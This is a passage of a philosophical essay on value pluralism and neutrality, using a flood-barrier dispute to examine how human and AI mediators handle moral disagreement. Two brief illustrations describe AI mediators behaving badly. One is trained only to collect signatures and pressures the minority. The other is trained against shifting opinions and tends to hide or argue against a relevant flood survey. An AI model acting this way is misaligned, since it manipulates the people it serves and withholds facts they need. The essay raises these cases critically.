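Hampshire's argument is weakest where it moves from private thought to public duty. A review in The New York Review of Books reports his observation that even dictators must listen to their generals and admirals. But a dictator listens to them because he wants to win, which he can do without hearing the people he means to crush. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* concludes that Hampshire failed to give the principle of hearing the other side a universal foundation, and tries to derive it from a basic idea of procedural equality instead. This looks more promising because it explains why the other side deserves a hearing, not just why hearing it is useful. But equality is a substantive value, and a community that leaves such matters to its elders might not accept it.

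In *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, Joshua Cohen objects to an earlier statement of Hampshire's view on the grounds that procedure and substance are connected. He argues that if people with opposed moralities can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some matters of substance. The barrier case supports at least the connection, because the residents cannot agree to "hear everyone" until they decide whether anybody speaks for the dead, or for the children who will live behind the wall. But the connection could also be grounds for pessimism. As Cohen points out, a nihilist can accept it and conclude that moral disagreement undermines both procedure and substance.

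Hampshire concedes that people sometimes put another value, such as the preservation of life, above fair procedure. That is a large concession in a dispute about floods, because the six could appeal to the preservation of life whenever the hearing went against them. A hearing also does not settle the dispute by itself, since the six can listen attentively to all four descendants and then vote for A.

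### Terms that every reasonable person could accept

John Rawls and Charles Larmore would object to that vote because of its result. They hold that basic political terms are fair only if people with different outlooks could all accept the reasons for them. They base this on the fact that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different moral and religious views, not on value pluralism. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) summarises Larmore's *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) as saying that people may reasonably give different priority to legitimate considerations, so their disagreement need not come from ignorance or bias. Larmore later insisted that this claim differs from Berlin's pluralism, which is a theory about value that reasonable people also disagree about.

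When two people disagree in this way but want to go on reasoning with each other, Larmore advises them to set the disputed belief aside and argue from beliefs they share. He thinks they owe each other this out of equal respect, because using force on someone without offering a reason she could accept treats her as an obstacle.

Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus," in which each citizen supports the same principles of justice from within her own religion or philosophy. Cohen explains that this consensus is broader than agreement on democratic procedures, because it also covers matters such as liberty of conscience and fair distribution, and deeper, because it includes ideas about fairness and about what a person is.

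These theories concern a society's basic institutions, so applying them to one flood barrier stretches them. Still, a mediator could ask both sides to leave out reasons that the other could never accept, such as "the ancestors will punish us" and "they are only bones". The draft might say that the town protects every household from flooding and disturbs a family's sacred ground only if the family controls how. The six and the four could each accept that sentence for their own reasons. The mediator could also borrow Rawls's veil of ignorance and ask each resident what she would choose if she didn't know which group she was in. This might make some of them more generous, but even then they could disagree about how bad it is to move a grave.

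Hampshire complained that Rawls had found harmony only "within the liberal stockade". Every liberal society contains people whose morality rests on a supernatural authority, and they won't accept the priority of liberty. Cohen, who defends Rawls, quotes Hampshire's alarm at the claim that political values normally outweigh conflicting values. The complaint has some force in the barrier dispute. Safety is already the kind of reason any official could give, but the descendants have to translate their duty to the dead into religious freedom or family attachment, and may feel that this leaves out the point. A follower of Rawls can correctly answer that the restriction applies equally to both sides, but the descendants still bear most of the burden.

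The word "reasonable" is also a problem, because whoever applies it decides whose refusal matters. A resident who says that no grave may be moved, whatever the danger, might be judged unreasonable, and then the terms would not have to be acceptable to her. The previous section described the same difficulty with a resident who gives safety no weight.

### Peace without shared reasons

John Gray drops the demand for shared reasons. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that the liberal state began as a search for a modus vivendi, meaning terms of peaceful coexistence between people who don't share the reasons for them. According to a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *jake gray on the two faces of liberalism*, Locke and Kant saw liberal institutions as applying universal principles and toleration as part of the pursuit of an ideal form of life, while Hobbes and Hume saw these institutions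 as a means to peace. Gray prefers the tradition of Hobbes and Hume, and he thinks that many kinds of regime can pursue a modus vivendi, including some that aren't liberal.

This mediator would write no preamble about shared values. It would ask each side what it could accept and draft terms that satisfy both. The six might accept B as a strong wall with an expensive condition attached, and the four might accept it as a way to save the dead from the river. The mediator would not need to specify in the agreement which description is correct.

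In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer asks whether peace is just one more contested value, and imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather die fighting than coexist. More ordinary groups also disagree about what coexistence involves, and an arrangement that one considers peaceful can strike another as an intrusion. Under option C, for example, the six might think they had made a generous detour, while the descendants saw diggers working at the edge of the graves. Hausheer suspects that Gray's criticism of Rawls therefore applies to Gray himself.

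A settlement between groups can also fail people inside a group. Prospect's *what is a liberal society* asks whether a legislator who followed Gray should let a sect deprive girls of an education, and the reviewer admits not knowing even on what basis to answer. One of the four descendants may want a dry house more than an undisturbed cemetery and be afraid to tell her relatives. If the mediator bargains only with the descendants as a group, it will never find out. Rawls had a different worry, that terms resting on a balance of power last only as long as the balance does. If two of the descendants moved away, the remaining residents would have less reason to keep their promises about the reburial.

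Peace doesn't seem to depend on liberal principles, which supports Gray's view. The New York Review of Books review of his book notes that Singapore has recently avoided religious strife better than some liberal regimes have. One country is weak evidence, and the absence of strife doesn't show what people gave up for it, but Gray only needs to show that peace is possible without liberal principles.

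### The liberal pluralists

The pluralists William Galston and George Crowder think Gray gave up too much. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston argues that a state which forces people into one way of life must be able to show that this way of life is better than the ones they would have chosen. If there are many genuine values and no ranking of them is right for everybody, the state usually can't show this. He infers a strong presumption in favour of "expressive liberty", the freedom of people and groups to live by their own deepest beliefs. He extends this presumption to internally illiberal groups, as long as their members can leave and the state protects basic goods such as life.

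In a 1994 article, Crowder argued that pluralism gives liberalism no support, and Berlin and Bernard Williams wrote a joint reply. By *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he had changed his mind, and argued that anyone who takes plural values seriously should want a society with room for many of them. He also argued that people who must choose between values that have no common measure need to reflect critically on their own commitments, so a pluralist should value personal autonomy. He disagrees on this point with Galston, who thinks that a state that promotes autonomy will crowd out communities that live by tradition.

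Galston and Crowder would give a mediator different instructions. Galston's presumption puts the burden of proof on the six, who would have to show that protecting lives requires overriding the descendants' practices. Option A would fail at once because leaving out the ceremony makes nobody safer. Crowder would want the mediator to talk to each descendant alone and make sure that she had examined her own view. This could be a relief for the timid relative. But an elder who believes that the living owe the dead obedience, and that private doubts are irrelevant, might regard the interview itself as an attack on his values.

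### Whether pluralism leads to liberalism

The elder's reaction brings out a problem for the whole approach. If values are plural, it is unclear why autonomy, diversity or even fairness should outrank the others. Berlin wrote in 1958 of pluralism "with the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails", negative liberty being freedom from interference. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Basic values conflict, and no general ranking of them is right for everyone.
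2. People therefore have to choose between them.
3. Since they have to choose, the freedom to choose is valuable.
4. Institutions should therefore protect that freedom and should not impose one way of life.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because something can be unavoidable, like dying, and still not be valuable. Berlin does say that people prize the freedom to choose because of their situation, but this only describes what they prize. Step 4 has a different gap, because even if freedom of choice is valuable, it is one value among several. By step 1, nothing guarantees that it takes priority when it conflicts with solidarity or piety.

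Gray's doubt concerns the second gap. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, summarises his position as holding that the only political doctrine that fits value pluralism is a modus vivendi, which can take various forms. A regime that puts social cohesion ahead of individual choice gives up something real, but so does a liberal regime, and pluralism alone is not enough to determine which loss is worse. Robert Talisse, who criticised Galston in a 2004 article and returned to the subject in *Value Pluralism and Liberal Politics* (2011), goes further, doubting both that pluralism is the best account of value and that it supports liberal politics. On the second point, he objects that how to act on values doesn't follow from a theory of what they are like. A person could accept all of step 1 and still decide to impose their own ranking because no ranking is correct.

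Most of the defenders' replies add a premise. Galston adds that coercion always needs a justification. Many people accept this, but a theocrat might think that leaving people in error needs a justification just as much. Crowder, in his argument from diversity, adds that more kinds of value are better than fewer. Yet a world of very different illiberal societies might contain more variety than a world of similar liberal ones, so the argument doesn't clearly favour liberalism everywhere. His argument from autonomy shows at most that critical reflection helps people choose well, and such reflection may still do a community more harm than good.

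Berlin's own position is easier to defend than the word "entails" suggests. In the same lecture he defended some individual freedom but denied that it is the sole or even the dominant criterion of social action, and he mentioned compulsory schooling as a justified restriction. He later told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but that "they are not logically connected".

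Mehta offers a more practical reply, arguing that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes. That could well be true of the ten residents, who can all read, vote and hire lawyers. But the argument depends on what counts as "half-decent" and on facts about modern life that could change. Rossi (2019) argues in *Can modus vivendi save liberalism from moralism?* that Gray's approach copes with diversity better than the usual defences of liberalism do, but leaves liberalism with no privileged standing over other regimes.

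Pluralism, then, doesn't logically imply that anyone should be neutral. It removes one common excuse for imposing a ranking of values, that everyone who sees clearly would share it, but it doesn't forbid imposing one for some other reason. A mediator therefore can't justify even-handedness simply by pointing out that values are plural. Its role is a better justification, because the residents asked for help and kept the decision for themselves, though this leaves open which kind of neutrality the mediator can promise them.

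### Keeping the conflict in view

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is suspicious of agreement, which is at least a good sign on all the views discussed so far. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that any consensus is the temporary result of someone's dominance and always excludes somebody. In her view, calling such a result rational or reasonable hides the power that produced it and makes it harder to challenge. She still hopes that enemies, who try to destroy each other, can become adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so.

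Hampshire called a compromise smart if both opposing forces stay at full strength and the tension between them remains visible. He thought most people and communities settle for something more relaxed.

If the residents chose B, Mouffe's mediator would record that six residents wanted the direct line, and that four gave up the burial ground because they were outnumbered and still think the decision wrong. The mediator would not claim that everyone agreed B was best, and would set a date for reopening whatever could still be changed. Mouffe's criticism also applies to machines that search for consensus, since a fluent draft can make it sound as if the losing side agreed.

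Some residents would find such a document painful to live with, and a few might prefer the soothing version. Mouffe's account also depends on some agreement. The adversaries she describes share an allegiance to liberty and equality but interpret these ideas differently, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". This consensus excludes people who reject both ideas. She is open about the exclusion, but it means that her mediator has to draw a boundary, much as Rawls's does.

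### Dworkin's unity of value

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that pluralists had mistaken badly defined values for conflicting ones. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), whose title alludes to an essay by Berlin, he sided with the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, over the fox, who knows many things.

Dworkin's argument is easiest to follow with liberty and equality. Berlin wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs" and concluded that a society must give up some liberty to protect the weak. This assumes that liberty means being able to do whatever one wants. Dworkin asks why anyone would value liberty in that sense. When the law stops a murderer, nobody thinks the murderer has lost something precious that the victim's life merely outweighed. He suggests that liberty is better understood as the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own, while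 respecting the rights of others. On this account, the wolves lose no liberty worth having, and taxing the rich to help the poor may not violate liberty.

Dworkin believed that people could interpret all their values in this way, revising each in light of the others until they supported one another. He wasn't a monist in the sense used here, because he didn't reduce the values to one or measure them on a single scale. He also warned that failing to find the right answer doesn't show that there isn't one. Someone who claims that two values truly conflict is making a positive moral claim and has to defend it.

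Applying his method to the burial ground would mean asking what the duty to the dead is for. Perhaps it requires remembrance and respect, and a careful reburial on dry ground would fulfil it completely. Then B would satisfy both values, and the six would owe the four no apology. If an interpretation like this were right, the residents would face a difficult question they had not yet answered rather than an irreducible conflict.

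The murderer is an easy example for Dworkin, though, because almost nobody regrets the murderer's loss of freedom. The descendants would regret losing the ground, and telling them that their duty, properly understood, never covered it looks like winning the argument by definition. A pluralist can take their regret as evidence that Dworkin's interpretation has left something out, but that returns to the unresolved disagreement between Stocker and Hurka over what regret proves.

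Even if Dworkin is right, a mediator would still have most of its work to do. The ten residents would disagree about the correct interpretation instead of the weight of two values, and no expert could settle the disagreement by measurement. A mediator that worked out the unified answer itself and based its draft on that answer would be imposing an outlook, even if the outlook were true.

### Robinson's three ways to handle moral disagreement

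Anyone building an AI system has to turn one of these positions into a design. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) imagines an all-purpose "AI Decider" and asks how it should decide when the people it affects disagree morally. When two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the system should clearly look for the truth, and when one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, it should clearly find a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because, if there are moral facts, it is unclear which response is right. Robinson finds three approaches to moral disagreement in the literature on AI.

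A moral solution applies a theory or a set of principles and mostly ignores who believes what. A designer might build in the theory she thinks is true, although Robinson found hardly anyone who recommends this. She might instead look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, or principles they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. But people often don't agree on enough to settle the case, and they can disagree about what a hypothetical agreement would contain and whether it binds them.

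A compromise solution uses the disagreement as input to a fair method, such as voting or combining people's judgements. Robinson cites Freedman and colleagues, who asked people which patient characteristics should count in matching kidney donors to recipients, and turned the answers into weights for the matching algorithm. Deliberation also counts as a compromise solution, but she regards it as a first step because people may still disagree afterwards.

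An epistemic solution treats people's moral views as evidence of the moral truth. The best-known version assigns a probability to each view and chooses the option with the highest expected moral value. An invented calculation shows how this could work for the barrier. Suppose the system takes the six-to-four split as its evidence and gives the six's view a probability of 0.6:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
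| Value if the six are right (0.6) | 10 | 4 |
| Value if the four are right (0.4) | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The system chooses C, although a majority vote would choose B. It does so because the four residents' view makes the difference between the two options larger. If the designer had put that view on a scale half as long, so that C was worth 5 when the four were right, C's expected value would fall to 4.4 and B would win, even though no resident had changed her mind. The number of people who hold a view is also doubtful evidence that it is right. Robinson points out that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote may yield only folk morality, just as a vote about physics would yield folk physics.

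Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because they are implausible unless people agree and incomplete even then. She finds no clear winner between compromise and epistemic solutions. Compromise may not be easier for people to accept, since an epistemic method can also give everyone an equal say and neither can guarantee acceptance. She also argues that value pluralism doesn't favour compromise just because compromise represents several values at once, since an epistemic method can take several values into account too. In her example, a diner who is unsure whether health or taste is the only thing that matters in food will choose meals that are good in both ways, just like a diner who thinks that both matter.

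A designer can't avoid choosing a starting rule by having the system consult people about the method as well. Robinson considers a system that plans to settle a disagreement about requiring seat belts by vote. If people also disagree about voting, the system could treat their views on method as evidence, conclude that a vote is probably right, and then hold one. But someone might dispute that step too, and however many layers the designer adds, the system still has to start with a rule that people will contest.

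Robinson calls these unavoidable and contested decisions "morally risky design choices". By moral risk she means the chance of making a moral mistake, combined with how much would be lost. She recommends choosing whichever approach minimises it. A vote based on people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than an epistemic method based on good evidence, but better information about the voters might make the vote less risky. She accepts that the rule doesn't favour any of the three approaches in general. The rule also isn't neutral, because estimating a moral loss requires a view about what counts as a loss, and a convinced utilitarian may see building in utilitarianism as the safest choice.

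Her argument concerns systems that make decisions. The residents can reject a mediator's proposal, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Robinson notes that even a system that only gives advice can affect people in morally significant ways, and a mediator has to choose a method before it can propose anything. The residents could choose the method themselves, which would help a good deal if all ten agreed on it.

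### Whether a pluralist design escapes the problem

Yaacov proposes a system that starts from pluralism. He criticises designs that treat moral disagreement as uncertainty about which theory is correct, because he thinks morality itself is complex. His system would have two levels. A universal level sets a moral threshold, which excludes arguments and outcomes that no acceptable morality could defend. A local level learns how a particular community weighs the remaining considerations. For example, if one country favoured merit over equality and another the reverse, the system would respect both preferences, but it would reject a local preference for discriminating against a religious minority.

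The system would use language models to reason in ordinary words. It would draw up a "moral map" of the people and considerations involved, then look for a way to satisfy everyone. When one patient wants a breeze and another can't bear the cold, for example, a robot nurse might put a quiet fan beside the first instead of opening the window. If no such solution existed, the system would try a compromise or compensation. If that failed too, it would choose the option with the strongest reasons, and the losing side's claim might still create a duty to apologise or make amends. This is more faithful to Berlin than a weighted sum would be, because the system keeps a record of the loss. For the barrier, it might choose B, together with a public acknowledgement of what the town had taken from the descendants. Yaacov has not built the system, which he describes as a conceptual sketch.

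Yaacov's proposal doesn't escape Robinson's point. To set the threshold, Yaacov would train the system on philosophical writing that rejects relativism, and then on cases where a sound principle leads to an indefensible result, such as killing one person for organs that would save five. Somebody has to choose the writing and decide which results are indefensible. At the local level, somebody has to choose whose judgements the system learns from. Yaacov calls the choice between experts and laypeople a substantive question and leaves it open. His use of probabilities doesn't escape the point either. He treats them as measures of how much a consideration counts, while a designer of an epistemic system treats them as degrees of confidence, but the same numbers could produce the same decision.

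His own example of the threshold is a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million. He would exclude this refusal because its consequences would be catastrophic, even though a major ethical tradition supports it. A descendant who holds that nobody may disturb the dead for any reason is making an argument of the same form. The flood threatens far fewer people, so whether the system weighed her argument or excluded it beforehand would depend on how its designers had trained it to recognise a catastrophe.

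One advantage of this design over a hidden set of weights is that the system reasons in words, so it could show the residents which arguments it had excluded and why, and they could object. To protect the descendant, the mediator would have to publish the excluded arguments along with the draft. Otherwise it would seem to have considered every argument, and she would have no way of knowing that it had left hers out.

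## Which kind of neutrality a mediator can promise

The ten residents will probably ask whether a mediator is neutral before they tell it anything. They wouldn't learn much from a plain "yes", because "neutral" can refer to several promises, and a mediator can keep one while breaking another.

### Aim, justification, effect and treatment

The political theorist Alan Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates four kinds of neutrality. He is writing about states whose citizens have different conceptions of the good, meaning different ideas of what is worth pursuing in life, but his distinctions also fit a mediator with small changes:

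- Neutrality of aim: the mediator doesn't try to make either side's values more successful.
- Neutrality of justification: the mediator's basic reasons for acting don't include a judgement that one side's values are better.
- Neutrality of effect: compared with some baseline, the mediator's actions don't leave one side's values more successful than the other's.
- Neutrality of treatment: the mediator gives both sides' values equivalent help and puts equivalent obstacles in their way.

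A mediator can aim at an outcome that one outlook favours without using that outlook to justify the aim. Suppose the town council wants the mediator to steer the residents towards option C because an old burial ground attracts tourists. If the mediator agreed, it would aim to preserve the graves, but its justification would be money and not any view about the dead.

A mediator can keep both of these promises and still be biased. Suppose a developer has trained an AI mediator only to collect signatures. Persuading four people is easier than persuading six, so the system spends a week talking the descendants into option B. It isn't trying to promote safety, and its reasons don't include a judgement that safety matters more, but the descendants would be right to call it biased. Patten makes the same point with a state that gives the majority's church official status. The legislators have no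 view on whether the church's teachings are true and only expect the link to make the government more respected. Their intentions are neutral in both senses, but they have still favoured one religion.

Under neutrality of effect, cases like this count as violations, but so does nearly everything else. It also needs a baseline, because B leaves the descendants worse off than the riverbank as it is now but better off than a plan for A that the council had already approved. Even if everyone accepted one baseline, an accurate survey of the ground would still help one side more than the other. Patten points out that basic liberties fail this test too, because they make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their members. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect couldn't all hold together, and he gave up on neutrality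 of effect as impossible.

An AI mediator that tries to have no effect on people's opinions could do harm. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains that developers could train such a system by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation and penalising any shift. But people sometimes ought to change their minds. If the survey showed that C would fail in the first big flood, a system trained this way would tend to hide the survey or argue against it.

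Neutrality of treatment means giving each side the same treatment, whatever the outcome. Patten imagines a public field that a local authority opens to any team sport. Many people want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game, but the authority has treated both groups alike. A mediator could likewise promise all the residents the same questions, the same number of redrafts, and the same demand for evidence. It could not promise that the graves would stay. Of the four promises, this is the easiest to keep and to check, because it concerns the mediator's own conduct and the residents could read a log of it.

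Patten describes three forms of equal treatment by states, and a mediator could adapt any of them. It could set general rules and otherwise keep out of the content. It could provide only what everyone finds useful, such as flood maps. Or it could give each side its own kind of help, such as an engineer for the six and an expert on burial customs for the four.

A mediator who promises equal treatment must also choose whether to apply it to individuals or to sides. If every resident gets ten minutes to speak, the six have an hour in total and the four descendants have forty minutes. If each side gets fifty minutes, each descendant has twelve and a half minutes and each of the six has a little over eight. For reasons like this, some philosophers doubt that neutrality of treatment avoids the faults Patten finds in its rivals.

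### Raz's case against neutrality

Joseph Raz thought that states shouldn't aim to be neutral. As Patten presents it, Raz's argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is that people can direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of valuable options, so a state that cares about autonomy will sometimes have to support those options. Everyone gains from having that range, so nobody can complain about paying for other people's tastes.

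Patten answers that modern societies already offer thousands of options. He quotes a later essay in which Raz himself supposes that just about all societies have enough options, though many shut the poor or minorities out of them. A state can remedy that exclusion by giving these groups access, which doesn't require ranking ways of life.

This answer is less convincing for the burial ground. A town that loses one of its sports clubs can still offer plenty to do, but the descendants may have only one place where their families lie, and no number of other options would replace it. A follower of Raz could say that the mediator should lean towards C. But the six could answer in the same terms, because people who drown lose all their options. Raz's argument explains why a third party might want to protect something valuable, but not what to do when two valuable things need the same ground.

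Patten's own case for neutrality rests on fairness. Suppose a town builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes and does nothing comparable for other pursuits. People who don't care for lacrosse then have less money for what they do care about. Patten says the town has denied them a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means pursuing the values they actually hold. It wouldn't help much if lacrosse were objectively better than the alternatives, because some people would never take to it and would still pay for it.

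He treats this as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. It is strongest when a policy touches religion, family or a duty that someone regards as non-negotiable. A state should burden religious commitments only for a compelling purpose that no gentler means would achieve. Flood protection is compelling, so this test wouldn't rule out B, but like Galston's presumption it would rule out A. Patten also excludes some outlooks from neutral treatment altogether. A resident who wanted to stamp out the descendants' religion couldn't demand neutral treatment for that wish, because granting it would deny the descendants the same opportunity the resident claims.

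Patten himself raises the hardest objection to his view, which is that a bystander who lets a bully hit someone weaker can hardly claim to have stayed impartial. If the six have a lawyer and the four don't, giving each side ten minutes may only confirm the six's advantage. Patten thinks it would be absurd to try to make every outlook equally successful, because the town would then have to find the cricketers more players. But he admits that neutral treatment is fair only if fairness is about people's shares of resources rather than how well their lives go, and he doesn't claim to have settled whether it is.

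His argument is also about an institution that can tax and imprison people. A mediator can't do either, so its reason to be even-handed still has to come from its role.

### The regress

The problem of the unit is one case of a more general difficulty:

1. A mediator has to follow some procedure, such as equal time for each person.
2. Any reason for preferring it to another procedure, such as equal time for each side, appeals to a value. Time for each person puts individuals first, and time for each side puts communities first.
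3. The parties may disagree about that value.
4. The mediator could use a further procedure to settle the disagreement, but it would need a reason for that one too, which leads back to step 2.

Robinson's designer met the same problem when people disagreed about whether to vote on seat belts. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value because it has to start from something that isn't neutral, and he doesn't see this as a flaw. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. Patten's argument shows that neutrality is coherent, but it won't satisfy someone who rejects the upstream value, such as the elder who objected to private interviews.

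A mediator has some better answers because it deals with ten particular people, not everyone who might disagree. The regress stops wherever those ten agree. If they all think that nobody should speak twice until everyone has spoken once, a mediator that adopts this rule takes a stand that nobody in the room opposes. The agreement has to be specific, though, because all ten may believe in fairness and still disagree about how to divide the time.

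Residents who don't share the value may still consent to the procedure. One who would have preferred equal time for each person can accept equal time for each side so that the talks can begin, and the mediator hasn't imposed it on her. How much her consent counts depends on what happens if she refuses. While the residents argue, nobody builds anything and the graves stay where they are, so the descendants can hold out for better rules. After a wet autumn the six may agree to almost anything. Consent also covers only what people know about. Residents who agree to a time limit haven't consented to a weighing of values inside a model if nobody has told them it is there.

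The remaining answer comes from Raz, who wrote, despite his criticism, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A mediator that draws lots for who speaks first is closer to neutral than one that always starts with the six. Nobody has to solve the regress to see this, because drawing lots is more even-handed in one respect and no less so in any other. Degrees don't help when each of two procedures is more even-handed in a different respect, as with the two ways of dividing time. A mediator can therefore use degrees of neutrality to discard the bad procedures, but the residents still have to choose among the rest.

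### Whether mediators answer for fair outcomes

The rules for human mediators call, roughly, for neutral treatment and neutral aims. The Model Standards, which forbid mediators to pursue high settlement rates, also require them to be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and to withdraw if they can't be.

In 1981 two scholars disagreed in the *Vermont Law Review* about whether this is enough. Lawrence Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that a mediator in an environmental dispute should also answer for the result. American labour mediators could lose their accreditation, be sued or be dismissed by the parties. Environmental mediators had no comparable controls, and an attempt to draft a code for them at a 1980 conference had failed. Their settlements also had wider effects, and could harm people who took no part in the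 negotiations or set off "environmental time bombs" for later generations.

Susskind therefore wanted these mediators to consider groups with weak or no representation, gains the parties had missed, long-term and spillover effects, and precedents. He accepted that this would make it harder to look neutral and keep the parties' trust. One of his cases was a dispute over the Foothills water project near Denver. Its mediator, Congressman Wirth, had publicly backed one party's position beforehand, and Susskind thought Wirth's political clout had helped.

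In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, Stulberg (1981) replied that someone like Wirth may be useful but isn't a mediator. Parties might not confide in him, and they would wonder whether he was setting the agenda, or even the meeting times, to get the result he wanted. An agreement that relied on his power might last only as long as his career. Stulberg also asked who had authorised the mediator to protect the public or find the best possible outcome. A mediator doesn't know what absent people would have said, and making sure no better deal existed would mean examining every technical option and its effect on everyone concerned. Stulberg feared that the role would invite "philosopher-kings".

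Suppose the ten residents settle on C, and the longer wall pushes floodwater towards a village downstream. Susskind's mediator would have to raise the matter and perhaps resist the deal. Stulberg's could raise it too, but as a practical question, because he thinks a mediator should make the parties consider how outsiders who could block the deal will react. His mediator would mention the villagers if they had a lawyer, but would have much less reason to mention them if they were poor and knew nothing about the plan. That seems to me the weakest part of his position.

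Stulberg also considers deals that are plainly wrong. If an employer and a union agree on racially discriminatory hiring, the mediator should ask whether the plan is legal, whether they would accept its principle if it applied to everybody, and whether it will really serve their interests. If they persist, the mediator can leave, but Stulberg says the mediator makes that decision as a moral agent, not as a mediator. A human can keep the two roles apart. An AI system's developer has to decide, at least roughly, which deals will make it stop, and that decision is built into the system before any parties arrive. Residents who want to know how neutral the system is should therefore ask which deals those are.

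The two agree about disclosure more than their exchange suggests. Susskind proposed that would-be mediators state their views on weak parties, joint gains and precedents in advance. Stulberg did not object to an intervener announcing such commitments, as long as the parties chose to go ahead, though he thought they would be hiring something closer to an expert. An outlook that the parties can see and refuse isn't imposed on them. The title "mediator" still matters, because people who hear it will expect somebody with no stake in the result. Three decades later, Stulberg (2012) still held that a neutral mediator makes the process an important form of justice, and that without neutrality a mediator is hard to tell from a bully or a philosopher-king.

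### Who speaks first

Mediators can follow every rule on impartiality and still give one side an advantage. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, studied neutrality as something that happens in conversation rather than a quality of the mediator. They taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak simply denied or rebutted the first person's story. The mediators they interviewed thought outcomes needed some standard of fairness but couldn't say what it was.

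In *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings*, Guinee (2018) summarises the finding by saying that the first story tends to "colonize" the later ones, so the outcome is usually tied to it. If the six begin with last winter's flood, the descendants become the people who object to flood protection. If the descendants begin with a grandmother's funeral, the six become the people who want to dig her up. Whichever side speaks second then spends its turn rejecting that role and never gets to its own account. The figure of 24 in 30 shows how people reply, though, and doesn't measure the advantage of speaking first, since people who open a session may sometimes do well because they have the stronger complaint.

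Cobb recommends private sessions before the joint meeting, so that everyone arrives with a complete story. Guinee suggests having people write down their views before anybody frames the discussion. An AI mediator can easily do both by collecting ten written accounts before any resident reads another's. But then the first story they all read is the system's own summary, and a summary that opens with the flood could frame the discussion just as a speaker who opens with it could. The mediator could give them two summaries, one that opens with the flood and one that opens with the graves.

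Ordinary techniques can look biased too. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, in *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias*, analyse a filmed small-claims hearing in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias. They show how encouraging a party or summarising her story can seem biased when the mediator does it more for one side. Disputants rarely make such accusations during a hearing, though some tell researchers afterwards that the mediator was unfair. A developer therefore can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its mediator is neutral.

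### Trust without neutrality

Some mediators never claim to be neutral. Wehr and Lederach (1991) studied the Esquipulas peace process in Central America, particularly mediation inside Nicaragua. They found that it relied on *confianza*, a relationship of trust, and on what they call "insider-partial" mediators, who come from within the conflict and have ties to it. They contrast these mediators with the neutral outsiders whom people in post-industrial societies tend to expect. Being an insider doesn't guarantee success. *Regional Organisations and International Mediation* uses the same distinction to examine a mission by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and finds that the mission performed important functions but faced severe obstacles.

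In the barrier dispute, the insider-partial might be a retired teacher whose aunt lies in the burial ground and whose kitchen floods. The other residents know her sympathies, and she will have to live among them afterwards. An AI system has no such ties and loses nothing if the settlement goes wrong, so it has more need of rules that the residents can check.

The mediator might borrow from another ideal, which Stray takes from professional mediators, who often describe themselves as "multi-partial". A multi-partial mediator takes each side's part equally rather than standing apart from both. It would help the descendants make the strongest case for the graves and help the six make the strongest case for the wall. This is still neutrality of treatment, but warmer. It would also partly solve the bully problem, because a party who argues badly would get help, though how much extra help she should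 get is again a question of units.

### Approximating neutrality in AI

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI system can be fully neutral on political questions. The concept of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility, the political centre is itself a position, and silence helps whoever is stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to know. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers also introduce biases, and because a language model's output is partly random, a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

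These arguments count against different promises. The point about silence shows that neutrality of effect is impossible, and the point about tolerance shows that neutrality has to start from some value, as Patten accepts. Neither point rules out a mediator asking both sides the same questions. The technical points are more worrying, because a mediator could follow an even-handed procedure perfectly and still word one side's case more persuasively.

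Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight techniques. In the barrier dispute these might work as follows:

| Technique | What the AI system would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss whether to move the graves | Gives no help, and may withhold facts people need |
| Avoidance | Describe how flood barriers work | Can confuse people, or hint at an answer |
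| Reasonable pluralism | Set out every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and the answer gets long |
| Output transparency | Label a draft as leaning towards safety | The lean is still there |
| Uniform neutrality | Give all ten much the same answer, whoever asks | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each resident a system that shares her outlook | Nobody hears the other side fairly |
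| System transparency | Publish a description of the system's general lean | The lean is still there |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let people consult several systems that differ | Harder to follow, and some answers may be harmful |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues also tested nine current language models on 7,314 political queries, and that refusals scored 100 per cent on safety but poorly on usefulness.

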